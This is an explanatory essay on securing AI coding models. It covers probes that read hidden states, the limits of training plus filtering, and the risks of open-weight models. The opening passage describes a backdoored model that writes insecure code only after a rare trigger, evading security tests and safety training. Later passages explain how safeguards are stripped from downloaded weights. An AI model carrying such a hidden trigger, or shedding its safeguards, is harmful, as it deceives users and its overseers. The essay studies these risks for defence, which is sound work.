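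Insecure behaviour is hardest to detect when ordinary tests don't trigger it. He and Vechev point out that someone could build SVEN's vulnerable prefix into a public model and redistribute it. Since the altered model solves almost as many programming problems as the original, users would have little reason to suspect it. A security test would expose a model that writes insecure code in general, but probably not one that does so only after a rare trigger, like the one-in-a-million comment described earlier. More safety training might not remove such behaviour either if none of the training requests contain the trigger.

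### Detectors that read internal states

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and examines its hidden states for signs of harmful prompts. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, fed labelled prompts to the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B. For each prompt, they saved the 4,096 numbers that the model's final layer produced at the last word or word fragment. They trained a small network, called a probe, to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using only those numbers.

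The probe has 12.6 million parameters, about 0.16% as many as the model. Its F1 scores on three public datasets were 99.1%, 82.7% and 83.5%. On the second dataset, it missed about 19% of the harmful items, and about 16% of its warnings were false. WildGuard, a separate filter model roughly 550 times as large as the probe, scored 84.4% on the second dataset and 81.9% on the third in other researchers' tests.

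The main advantage is speed. With separate filters for prompts and answers, a user waits for everything in turn:

waiting time = prompt filter + model + answer filter + network delays

A probe runs alongside the model, so the wait is only as long as the slower of the two. Khatri and colleagues' probe took less than a millisecond, while published times for separate filter models range from 4 to 1,430 milliseconds. A probe also reuses computation the model has already done, so Ball and colleagues' theorem about external filters that run much faster than the model doesn't directly apply.

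Khatri and colleagues argue, but haven't shown, that an attacker who can't see the hidden states will find a probe hard to evade. The 99.1% comes from plainly worded prompts, because they left out the dataset's jailbreaks, and they list resistance to attack as future work. They also tested only one model, and none of the datasets was about code. A probe that detects harmful requests wouldn't flag a request for a search page, even if the model was about to write an injectable query.

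Most deployers of hosted models can't use probes, because the developer's service returns text but not hidden states. Only the developer can train or run a probe in that case. A deployer with downloaded weights can do both, but will probably need to retrain the probe after changing the model, since the same hidden-state values may represent something different in the new one.

### Can training and filtering remove harm together?

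If training makes harmful answers rare and a filter catches most of the rest, the two might seem able to eliminate them. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* argues that they can't under certain conditions. A model's support is the set of answers it has some chance of giving, however small. Training preserves the support if every answer that was possible before is still possible afterwards:

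if P_before(y | x) > 0, then P_after(y | x) > 0

Here P(y | x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x. Common methods of safety training have this property in theory because they multiply probabilities by a positive factor:

P_after(y | x) ∝ P_before(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y))

The reward r is low for harmful answers, and β sets how strongly it counts. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are harmful and training multiplies their weight by e⁻⁵, or about 0.0067, while leaving the others alone. The harmful share becomes:

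(0.10 × 0.0067) / (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.0067) ≈ 0.07%

A stronger penalty makes this smaller, but never zero.

The other condition is that the filter is bounded, meaning it can query the model at most q times per prompt. For example, it might request q answers and choose the one that looks safest. The paper's main proposition is that, for any fixed q, some positive rate of harm gets past every such filter. It sketches proofs based on harm that the filter can't recognise, either because cryptography hides it or because the filter has too few queries to learn what it looks like.

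The proposition is too strong as stated, because a filter that answers every prompt with "I can't help" makes no queries and lets nothing harmful through. It also needs to require that the filter always passes on one of the model's answers. Even then, the remaining harm can be tiny. If 10% of answers are harmful and the filter recognises harm perfectly, it fails only when all q answers are harmful. For four independent answers, the probability of this is 0.1⁴, or once in 10,000 prompts.

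Zero probability is also a strange standard for language models, which usually give every possible next word at least a tiny probability. Even a model that had never seen malware would give every malicious program some chance of appearing. The argument therefore applies equally to a model that knows how to write malware and to one that would produce it only by an astronomically unlikely accident, whereas deployers care about how often a model produces it.

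The experiments used prompts about cybersecurity and other unsafe topics. With a filter that chose among the model's answers, the share of harmful answers from a 3-billion-parameter model fell from 42% with one query to 28% with 16 queries and 26% with 64. For a 120-billion-parameter model, it fell from 24% to 12% and then 9%. The paper describes this as a plateau above zero, though both rates were still falling when the experiment stopped. Keyword rules both scored the harm and guided the filters, so the results may reflect the rules as much as the models. The paper doesn't claim that alignment is impossible.

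Safety training mostly makes a behaviour less likely and leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Users of a hosted model can only try to reach that knowledge through prompts, but someone with the weights can retrain the model to restore the behaviour.

### Models that anyone can download

In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party put the cost of removing the safeguards from one leading Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing. A downloaded model is also hard to trace, because people can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

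The committees investigated why American companies use Chinese models with downloadable weights. Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding product Cursor (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The models are cheap and easy to customise, and they work well. The committees want the government to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, support American alternatives and establish an "AI bill of materials", a record of the models a product contains.

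Some risks have little to do with the code a model writes. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the committees found that running a model on American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. A company that replaces a coding model also keeps the code the old model wrote, including any flaws in it.

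Misuse is the more pressing concern, because the best open models are now good at cyberattacks. In 2025, NIST announced that the Chinese company DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance and security. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June 2026, had cyber capabilities level with those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. CAISI (2026) also found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits as an agent, so a user might not need to remove the safeguards to misuse it. In September, an American developer reported that a newer Z.ai model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer competes with Z.ai, but NIST also rated the newer model the most cyber-capable open-weight model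 yet.

Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 worldwide when Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. How much this matters depends on the safeguard:

| Safeguard | What someone with the weights can do |
|---|---|
| Filter or probe | Run the model without it |
| SVEN's secure prefix | Leave it out, or use the vulnerable one |
| Trained refusals | Train them away |
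| Trained secure coding | Train it away, but an honest user has no reason to |

Neither filters nor refusals will stop a capable criminal who runs the model privately. Training a model to write secure code, by contrast, benefits the people who run it. A developer who trains an open model to write parameterised queries improves every copy, including those whose deployers never install a scanner.

#### The case for open models

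François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, argue that openness can make AI safer. Outsiders can examine an open model's internal workings, and deployers can control every safety tool around it without worrying that the developer will suddenly change the model. They also cite CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, on the long debate over publishing security tools that attackers can also use. Most security specialists think that publication helps defenders more than attackers, who often get such tools anyway.

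The research on secure coding supports the first part of this argument. SVEN, PurpCode, SecPI and the probe by Khatri and colleagues all needed access to a model's weights or hidden states. PurpCode started from Alibaba's Qwen, and SecPI used solutions written by DeepSeek's R1, so some of the best public work on secure code depends on the kind of model that the House committees warn about. CISA's comparison is less convincing for the most capable models, because an agent that builds complete exploits does most of an attacker's work, while a published scanner helps someone look for flaws.

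Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) quotes a blunter defence from Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia: "open-source models that are excellent should be used." The article itself proposes that all models, American or foreign, open or closed, should have to pass the same tests, including tests for jailbreaks, agent hijacking and backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a secret trigger). Common tests are a fairer basis for restrictions than a model's nationality. But the article treats backdoors as simple to measure, which they aren't when testers don't know the trigger.

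A deployer that downloads a model has to supply its own filters. It should also get the weights from the original developer and record every later change. But it can add a probe or train the model on flaws from its own projects. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that open-weight models don't generally write less secure code, which suggests that a careful deployer gives up little by choosing one.
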